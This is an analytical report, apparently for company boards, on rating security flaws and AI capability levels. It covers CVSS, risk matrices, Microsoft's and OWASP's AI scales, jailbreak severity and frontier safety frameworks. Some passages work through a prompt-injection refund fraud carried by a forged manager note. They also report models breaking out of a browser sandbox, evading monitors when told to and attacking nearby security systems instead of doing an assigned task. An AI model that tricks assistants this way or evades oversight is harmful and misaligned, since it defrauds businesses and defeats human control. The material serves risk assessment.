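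A 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, summarised by Wunder and colleagues, had a similar result. The 384 respondents rated flaws under version 2, and in 38% of cases their severity rating differed from the one in the US government's vulnerability database.

In the newer study, people who had used CVSS for many years did no better than newcomers. Those who consulted the official guidance while scoring did better, but around 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted to deliberately picking an unsuitable value to get a low score. With its decimal point, a score chosen this way still looks measured. Even so, about three-quarters of participants found CVSS useful, and some valued it as a common language for talking to customers.

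One way to check the score for an important finding is to have two people score it separately. If they give it 8.1 and 6.4 because they disagree about whether a customer has to click a link, the board paper should report both scores and the reason for the difference. The disagreement may also show that a fact still needs to be established. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish all the metric values with it, so readers can see where two raters disagreed.

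### What happens to risks in a matrix

A risk matrix, or heat map, adds likelihood, which a base score lacks. An assessor places each risk in a likelihood band and an impact band. The colour of the cell where the two bands meet gives the rating, and most of a heat map's problems come from the use of these bands.

Suppose the retailer's matrix splits yearly likelihood at 10% and 50%, and impact at $1m and $10m. Each cell then covers a range of *expected loss*, which is likelihood multiplied by impact:

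| Likelihood in a year | Impact under $1m | Impact $1m to $10m | Impact over $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Green: up to $1m | Yellow: $0.5m to $10m | Red: over $5m |
| 10% to 50% | Green: up to $0.5m | Yellow: $0.1m to $5m | Yellow: over $1m |
| Under 10% | Green: up to $0.1m | Green: up to $1m | Green: no upper limit |

If the middle cell of a heat map covers probabilities of 10% to 50% and losses of $1m to $10m, expected losses within it range from $0.1m to $5m, so two risks can differ 50-fold and share the cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, called this loss of detail "range compression". By his analysis, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

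A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. The retailer might have these three:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: forged authorisations | 11% | $1.1m | $0.12m | Yellow |
| B: leak of customer records | 9% | $9m | $0.81m | Green |
| C: refunds issued by mistake | 90% | $0.9m | $0.81m | Green |

Only A would get the board's attention, although B and C each have an expected loss nearly seven times as large. A director might reasonably object that expected loss is a poor guide, since one $9m loss could hurt the company more than regular small ones. But that objection makes the rating of B look even worse.

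Better bands wouldn't fix the problem. Risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, because a higher impact can make up for a lower likelihood. The cells have straight edges, so the curve passes through cells of different colours. Where it does, some risks in the lower-rated cell have a higher expected loss than some in the higher-rated one.

Cox's third result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. This negative correlation is common, because companies tend to suffer many small losses and few large ones. A, B and C follow that pattern. Their colours on the matrix allow two comparisons, A with B and A with C, and both are wrong. Tossing a coin would get one of the two right on average, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these. Negative correlation doesn't always cause this many errors. It does here because the three risks sit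 close to the edges of their bands, and a director looking at a finished heat map can't see how close they are.

### Colours, scores and fixes

Cox also worked out which colourings make sense, starting from three rules. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains his reasoning. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. A risk that grows steadily should pass through yellow before it reaches red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Only one colouring of a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours satisfies all three rules. It is green down the left side and along the bottom, red in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else, and the retailer's matrix uses it.

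Even this colouring works only if impact has an upper limit, and the retailer's last column has none. A 9% chance of losing $100m is green, although its expected loss of $9m is larger than the $5.6m expected from a 51% chance of losing $11m, which is red. With these bands, the first rule fails once losses can exceed $50m. The retailer could colour the bottom right cell red instead, but then a one-in-a-million chance of losing $11m, an expected loss of $11 a year, would get the highest rating. The rare, very large harms that most worry a frontier developer's board all fall in this cell.

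JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommend risk matrices. In one matrix, the top impact band started at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would have received the same impact rating as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout. Most of the papers also coloured their matrix cells inconsistently.

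Many companies number the bands and multiply the numbers to get a risk score. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that the ranking can then depend on which end of the scale the numbering starts from. If the retailer makes 3 the highest band on each axis, risk A scores 2 × 2 = 4, C scores 3 × 1 = 3 and B scores 1 × 2 = 2, so A comes first. If it makes 1 the highest band, so that a lower score means a greater risk, C scores 1 × 3 = 3, A scores 2 × 2 = 4 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6, so C comes first. Five of the 30 papers numbered their bands the second way, and the rest used the first.

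Moving a boundary can have a similar effect. If the retailer moved the likelihood boundary from 10% to 8%, the leak of customer records would turn yellow. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no established rules for choosing the boundaries, and many companies use the ones in their internal guidance.

The bands are especially misleading when a board is choosing which safeguard to fund. If one safeguard reduces the damage from a risk with a 40% likelihood from $9m to $1.1m, expected loss falls by about $3.2m, but the dot stays in the middle cell. Another safeguard, which reduces the likelihood of risk A from 11% to 9%, saves about $22,000 in expected loss and turns the dot from yellow to green. A board that relied on the heat map would fund the wrong one, which is why Cox concluded that the categories can't be the basis for spending on safeguards.

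### How people read risk matrices

Cox's argument is about what a matrix can express. Until recently, almost no experiments had tested whether readers understand one. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, matched to the population by age and sex. The experiments used the five likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the main dangers facing the country. The lowest band is under 0.2% and the highest is over 25%, and each boundary is about five times the one before. The five impact bands ran from "limited" to "catastrophic".

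In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw flood risks in one of four formats: an ordinary matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which of two had fallen more in likelihood. The average scores were:

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
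|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 7.20 |
| Growing cells | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells had a statistically significant advantage over the text, of about half a question. This suggests that an ordinary matrix helps readers only slightly more than a paragraph does.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the bands. Some people saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to show that each band was five times the previous one. The researchers told both groups about the fivefold steps, but people who saw the 1 to 625 labels scored 10.39 out of 18 on average, compared with 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. The difference remained large when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the 1 to 625 labels off the axis.

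The labels mattered far more than the picture. People who read plain text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, while those who saw an ordinary matrix numbered 1 to 5 with a separate key scored 7.60. Printing the meaning of each band on the axes instead of in a key made no significant difference overall, though it seemed to help people who saw a matrix and hinder those who read text. The readers who did best saw a matrix with growing cells, the new labels and the explanations on the axes. They scored 11.05, which still meant getting more than a third of the questions wrong.

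These participants were members of the public who saw only one or two risks at a time. Directors who have used heat maps for years may do better with the format they know, and Sutherland and colleagues suggest some training before a company changes formats. The experiments measured understanding, not the quality of decisions, and they didn't test the effect of colour, which is the first thing most people notice on a heat map.

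A company that copies the labels has to make sure they match its own bands. The retailer can't number its likelihood bands 1, 5 and 25, because their boundaries don't rise by a constant factor. It could split impact at $100,000, $1m and $10m and label the bands 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Sutherland and colleagues warn that such numbers can make a rough estimate look exact, although they think vague words are the greater danger.

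### The case for keeping the heat map

Risk matrices remain popular despite these criticisms. The 2026 edition of NACD's handbook on cyber risk still suggests a heat map of the company's top five risks. Defenders argue that matrices are quick to fill in, give a meeting something to discuss and work when data is scarce.

Filling in a matrix saves less time than it seems to. To put a risk in the middle row, somebody has to judge that its likelihood is between 10% and 50%. Writing "10% to 50%" in the board paper takes no longer and gives directors more information than a yellow dot does.

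Scarce data is a reason to show a range. The retailer's threat model gave a range of 24 to 2,400 fraudulent refunds a year before the $50 limit, with a main estimate of 240. If the average refund were $500, the yearly loss would be between $12,000 and $1.2m. A matrix is easy to fill in with poor data because it has no place to show that the data is poor. Here, the main estimate of $120,000 would put the risk in the lowest impact band, and the board would not learn that the loss might belong in the next one.

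The argument that heat maps prompt discussion is better. If the fraud manager puts a risk in the top row and the engineer puts it in the bottom row, they learn that they disagree and can find out why. A rough grid on a whiteboard may be all they need. But most of this benefit goes to the people in the room, because directors who receive the finished map a month later see one dot and no record of the disagreement.

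There is little direct evidence on whether risk matrices lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found more than 100 papers on using them in oil and gas, but no published study showing that they improved risk management. Sutherland and colleagues later found that some designs slightly improved understanding. This does not prove that matrices make decisions worse, since a board without one might have no organised view of its risks.

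A board hardly needs a heat map to sort five risks. A table takes up about as much space and can show each risk's likelihood, possible loss (in money where the company can estimate it) and change since the last meeting. If directors also want a heat map, staff can avoid the worst errors by printing the limits of each band on the axes, drawing an uncertain risk as a bar across several cells, listing very large but unlikely harms separately and never multiplying band numbers together.

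### Ratings based on what attackers do

Software security teams have had to look beyond severity because there are too many flaws for any company to treat every "high" or "critical" one as urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that companies and researchers had disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw with a score of 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that criminals are using to spread ransomware.

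The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with a 90.534% chance of exploitation, at the 95th percentile, which means that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. The two figures are easy to confuse in a board paper, and the error could be serious because a flaw at the 95th percentile may still have only a small chance of exploitation if most flaws have almost none.

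EPSS draws on records of real attacks. When version 4 came out, Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, put the number of flaws with evidence of exploitation at around 12,000 a month. Empirical Security released the current version in June 2026. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the company reports a 23% improvement over the previous version and says Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams facing a surge of flaws found with AI. An EPSS score only partly covers the likelihood that CVSS leaves out, because it gives the chance that someone will exploit the flaw anywhere, not at this company in particular. It also does not measure the damage.

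A list of flaws that attackers are known to have used is simpler still, because it records exploitation that has already happened rather than predicting it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CVSS SIG recommends as a free source for the threat metric. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, reports that a 2026 directive tells US federal agencies to set priorities by real-world risk, and that CISA ended its weekly bulletin of new flaws that September. Under the directive, agencies have 72 hours to fix the highest-risk exploited flaws on systems open to the public.

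A flaw gets onto such a list only after somebody has been attacked through it, so its absence is weak evidence of safety. Old entries, on the other hand, can overstate the current threat. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software, has a CVSS score of 10. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) gives it only 3 on the company's own scale, because many of those still scanning for it are probably security researchers and testers. CrowdSec sells data on current attacks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that a flaw can remain severe long after most attackers have stopped using it.

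EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover publicly catalogued flaws in software products. The retailer's forged authorisation works because of how one company set up one assistant, so it would normally appear in neither. The retailer can still look for evidence of real attacks by searching its own chat logs for fake authorisations. If it found three real attempts, the board would learn that people are already trying the attack, which it could not learn from the 15% success rate or a "high" label.

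### Ratings that end in an action

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst answers a short series of questions about a flaw, and a decision tree turns the answers into an action instead of a score, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next routine update. A CVSS rating can be one of the inputs, and CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* sets out the CVSS bands in a form that a tree can use.

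The method doesn't depend on a public catalogue, so it suits AI findings better than EPSS does. A very small tree for the retailer's assistant might look like this:

| Has anyone used the flaw outside a test? | Could it expose customer records? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Switch the function off now |
| Yes | No | Fix it within a week |
| No | Yes | Cut the assistant's access to records until staff have fixed it |
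| No | No | Fix it in the next routine update |

Directors can discuss and approve these rules before there is a finding, which turns their risk appetite into instructions. A manager who later disagrees with an action has to dispute a particular answer, such as whether the flaw could expose records. That is easier to settle than whether the flaw "feels like" an 8.

A decision tree can also treat very different cases alike. This one would allow a week to deal with a fraud whether it had already cost $50 or $10m, because neither question is about money. The retailer could add a third question with a dollar limit, but it would have to choose that limit, just as it had to choose the bands of its matrix. Directors are likely to have an opinion on the limit, even if they have none on whether $1m should separate "low" impact from "medium", because they can see that it determines how much money the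 company can lose before somebody switches the assistant off.

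## Ratings made for AI: flaw scales and capability levels

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model to the public. The release was consistent with the designation, because a capability level describes what a model could do if nothing stopped it, and such a capability needs safeguards strong enough to contain it. Boards see the same words in severity ratings, which describe a flaw in a particular system that needs to be fixed. If a security team had reported a "critical" flaw in a product, the company would probably have held the release until somebody fixed it.

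### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems, which its security staff use to sort reports of flaws in the company's own products. An assessor finds the type of flaw in a table and then looks up its effect. For *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore, there are three possible results:

- **Critical:** the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and no user has to do anything.
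- **Important:** the attacker can do the same, but only if a user clicks on something.
- **No security severity:** the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft assesses this separately, as a content issue.

The ratings for other types of flaw depend on other facts. Tampering with a model's training data is rated Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content, and Low if it affects only the attacker. Copying a model through its normal interface is rated Critical if the model is confidential and Low if it is public.

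An assessor can use the table in minutes, and a director can see why a flaw got its label. But the difference between Critical and Important depends on whether a user has to act, and trained CVSS raters disagreed widely on a similar question. The table also gives the same rating to a leak of one customer's data and a leak of a million customers' data. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table does not show how much this changes the rating.

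### OWASP's score for AI agents

An AI agent can make a flaw more damaging than it would be in ordinary software, because the agent acts by itself and can reach other systems. The software security non-profit OWASP built its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on this idea and released version 0.8 in March 2026. An assessor follows five steps:

1. Give the flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score.
2. Give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features and add them up. The features are acting without human approval, powerful tools, control through ordinary language, use of information about its surroundings, unpredictable behaviour, poor records of its reasoning, memory, changing identities, work with other agents and the ability to modify itself.
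3. Choose a threat multiplier: 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it works and 0.5 if it is only theoretical.
4. Calculate the uplift, which is (10 − base score) × (feature total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier, and add it to the base score.
5. Multiply the result by 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

The severity bands are the same as in CVSS. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, or low. The assistant's features add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5, and the final score is 7.1, or high. OWASP interprets such a large uplift as a reason to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This helps a board decide which fix to fund.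 But the rating is high even though OWASP gave this assistant 0 for tools and the flaw leads only to wrong answers.

All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated high or critical, although four had medium or low base scores. The examples illustrate serious risks with no effective safeguards in place, so real scores should vary more. The score also depends little on the number of people harmed. An attack that shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2, and one that uses a faked identity to extort a single chief executive scores 9.3. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent.

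The last step can decide whether a board hears about a flaw. With partial safeguards the highest score is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated critical, and with strong safeguards it is 6.7, so none can be rated high. If a company sends only critical findings to its board, an assessor who describes the safeguards as "partial" keeps every finding from reaching it. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work.

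| What a board would want to know | Microsoft's table | OWASP's score |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts does the attack take? | Not shown, though Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation | No success rate; one feature records that behaviour varies |
| How many people could it reach? | Separates the attacker from other users, but does not count them | Not counted |
| Can the company undo the damage? | Not covered | Not covered |
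| Which tools can the system use? | Only through the actions an attacker could take | Scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for reach and privilege |

### One finding on both scales

Suppose the retailer uses both scales to rate its forged authorisation, the fake note from a manager. Microsoft's top rating requires an action "on behalf of another user". One assessor might argue that the assistant acted on behalf of the manager named in the note, and that the flaw is Critical because no real user had to click on anything. Another might reply that the manager never used the system and that the fraudster collected money from the retailer. The table has no row for an attacker who steals from the company that runs the assistant, and the closest remaining row, manipulated output, has no security severity.

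A reasonable CVSS base score to use in OWASP's calculation is 6.9, because anyone can carry out the attack over the internet and it does limited damage to the accuracy of the retailer's records. The assistant gets 1 for acting without approval and 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language. It gets 0.5 each for limited tools, use of context, variable behaviour, incomplete logs and memory within a session, for a total of 4.5. The testers have shown that the attack works, so the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the uplift is 3.1 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.4.

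| Scale and assumption | Rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, if the manager counts as another user | Critical |
| Microsoft, if the manager does not count | No security severity |
| OWASP, before the $50 limit | 8.3, high |
| OWASP, with the $50 limit as a partial safeguard | 6.9, medium |
| OWASP, with the limit, but 1 instead of 0.5 for incomplete logs | 7.0, high |

The same finding can therefore get any rating from none to critical, depending on the scale and on a few debatable choices. None of the ratings reflects the 15% success rate. The board would learn more from this:

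> Anyone with a free account can sometimes trick the assistant into refunding goods that nobody bought. This worked in 30 of 200 test attempts. We estimate that in four cases out of five, the money would be gone before staff could cancel the refund. Staff must now approve refunds above $50, but a fraudster could still make many smaller claims, and we have not yet tested the assistant with this limit.

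### Ratings for jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak's severity depends on what the model can do once the safeguards fail, so rating one means assessing both the flaw in the safeguards and the model's capabilities. In 2026, after redeploying its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

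Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. The total sets a minimum level. Staff may raise the level, for instance if they have no quick fix, but may not lower it. This rule makes it harder for someone to get a rating lowered before it reaches the board, although they could still give the individual factors low scores.

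On this scale, a rating can fall without anyone fixing anything. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour rates CJS-0. If a board sees a rating drop from one quarter to the next, it should ask whether the company improved its safeguards or attackers got better tools elsewhere.

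Outside testers have their own reason to want a shared scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports from his testing organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

### What crossing a capability threshold means

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes.

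OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical for cybersecurity. The model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

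*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes what each capability level requires. High capability in biology or cybersecurity requires security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, but in 2025 OpenAI had not specified them. The chief executive or a delegate decides on release, subject to the board's safety committee.

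Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **New weapons:** AI can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- **Sabotage:** people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access and some capacity for deception, so that sabotage by the AI could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
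- **Automated research:** AI can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research. The threshold is met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on its ability, so the same model could cross it in one organisation but not another. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, though it runs safeguards against them.

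For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The industry column is stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally. A director who skims the table could easily mistake a recommendation for a commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026.

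The policy also clarifies part of what Anthropic's share prospectus left uncertain about the board's role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide on release, then inform the board and the company's trust. Both bodies must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Directors asked for this approval need evidence about competitors' models as well as Anthropic's.

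The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Internal governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose policies include conditions for halting both development and deployment.

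These definitions change often. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons in May, and the July version was the fifth since February. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's August announcement that it would revise its framework too, although OpenAI still used the existing definition when it designated Astra two weeks later. A level in a board paper therefore means little unless the paper also states which version of the framework was used.

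### How directors can misread a level

OpenAI judged that its Astra model's *capability* was Critical, and that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Residual risk depends on both, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Astra was safer on two of OpenAI's measures than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the lower High capability level. In tests of attempts to jailbreak the models for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard hacking exercise. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

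Some risk remained when the decision was made to release Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct. A board needs to see the capability level and the evidence on safeguards separately, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

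A model below a threshold can still do serious damage. In the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. The retailer's losses from refund fraud don't depend on these thresholds, because an assistant can pay out a fraudulent $50 refund without any knowledge of weapons.

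A "below threshold" rating can also be a close call. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then used for automated AI research. But the company said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though the model had not crossed the threshold. A director who saw only the rating would not have known that the company doubted how long it could keep ruling the threshold out.

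A developer may also apply a higher level before it knows whether the model belongs there. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous knowledge of weapons, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. A director would have been wrong to read this decision as either confirmation of danger or a false alarm. Acting early makes sense when missing a real danger would do far more harm than applying unnecessary safeguards.

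OpenAI took a similar step with Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It confirmed the level 25 days later, after more tests. A board paper should therefore state whether tests have ruled a capability out, failed to rule it out or confirmed it. If the question is still open, directors also need to know what evidence would settle it and when to expect that evidence.

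Capability levels from different companies are not comparable, even on the same subject. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI that could replace the researchers or double the speed of progress. A model could easily meet the first standard and fall far short of the second, so a buyer can't conclude that an Anthropic model is less capable than an OpenAI model just because it has crossed no threshold.

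Many frameworks are too vague for a closer comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words with no measurable meaning, such as "severe". The scores cover the companies' written commitments, not what they did, and OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their approaches since.

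Even a precise threshold can become outdated. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, points out that a hacking skill that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice, as people find new flaws and fix old ones. It also notes that attackers and defenders can use the same skill.

### The case for keeping labels

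Labels let a security team sort findings quickly. A team with 200 reports can use Microsoft's table to pick out the few in which an attacker could take customers' data without anyone clicking anything, and look at those first. It can correct a wrong label later, after examining the flaw. A board paper has a different purpose, because by then the company should have had time to establish the facts behind the label.

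The stronger argument for capability levels is that they let a company decide what it will do before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Without a threshold, the staff who wanted a pause would first have had to argue about whether the results were bad enough to justify one.

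The company still had to build many of the safeguards after the alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of research tasks had yet to move to more secure systems. Monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. When a board approves a threshold, it should also find out whether the safeguards that threshold requires exist and what resources they would need.

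Vague wording also weakens a commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine companies' policies, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. They also found it unclear who would make the final decision. Directors can fix this in their own company by naming the person who decides and the action that follows.

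A label in a board paper needs certain facts beside it:

| Flaw rating | Capability level |
|---|---|
| The scale, its version and the choices behind the result | The developer, the framework's version and the threshold in plain words |
| The number of attempts and successes | Whether tests ruled the capability out, failed to rule it out or confirmed it |
| How many people one success could harm, and whether the company can undo it | Which safeguards are in place, and how they performed in tests |
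| Which tools and data the system could reach | What the model can reach in this company's installation |
| Who chose the rating, and whether anyone disagreed | Who judged the residual risk acceptable |

If the retailer's supplier moved the assistant to a model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, its directors might reasonably be alarmed. Management could explain the rating like this:

> The supplier has found that this model could break into well-protected computer systems if it had the right tools. Our assistant can only look up orders and issue refunds, and it cannot run programs or browse the internet. We have asked an outside tester to check those limits before we switch to the new model. The supplier's rating does not measure whether customers can trick the model into paying false refunds, so we will also repeat our own fraud test.

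## Stating likelihood and uncertainty so that readers understand

When staff replace a severity label with a plain sentence, they often use a word such as "likely" or "unlikely". People attach very different probabilities to these words and tend to assume that everyone else means the same thing by them. A manager who calls a data leak "unlikely" may mean a 5% chance, while a director may read it as 30%.

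### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the terms this way. The 223 volunteers were from the University of Illinois community, and 60% were students. Each read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave the probability they thought each was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, another could also look up the panel's scale, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each term.

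When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of readers' estimates fell outside the panel's range, compared with 41% when numbers were included. "Very unlikely" caused some of the worst misreadings. Without numbers in the text, half of the readers put it at 33% or more, although the panel means less than 10%. Some of this confusion may have come from the experiment, because the researchers had rewritten four sentences to use "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and three of them became double negatives.

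A later study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, had the same overall result. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that readers in every sample took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. If directors read the same way, they will think a "very unlikely" catastrophe is more probable than testers mean, and a "very likely" fraud less probable.

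*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting the scale of probability words that US intelligence agencies use. The researchers randomly divided 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, into four groups. All read the same eight statements from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what each probability word meant. The researchers measured the overlap between each person's range and the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

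| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The word only | 32% | 59% |
| The word, with a link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with a pop-up showing its range | 40% | 65% |
| The word, with its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link helped so little partly because fewer than half of the people who had it clicked on it. Those who clicked looked at the scale for an average of two of the eight statements. A glossary at the back of a board pack would probably do no better.

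Professionals disagree about these words too. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked the 24 forecasters of Scotland's avalanche service how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". The 19 who replied gave answers ranging from 8 to 64, and ten of them said 50 or fewer. The format of the question may explain part of the result, because skiers and climbers in the same study gave lower estimates as a number out of 100 than as a percentage.

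Ebert and colleagues suggest another reason, which could also apply to AI testers. When an event is rare and can kill, a 10% chance seems high, and calling it "unlikely" seems irresponsible. A tester who knows that a model almost always refuses to help with weapons might call a failure "likely" at a rate of 5%, meaning only that the rate is far too high.

### Published scales disagree

A company could adopt a published scale, but organisations define the same words differently. Teigen (2022) sets out three of the scales below in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, and the US figures come from Wintle and colleagues.

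| Scale | "Likely" | "Very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% | 5–20% |
| NATO | 60–90% | Under 10% ("highly unlikely") |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–10% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 5–10% |

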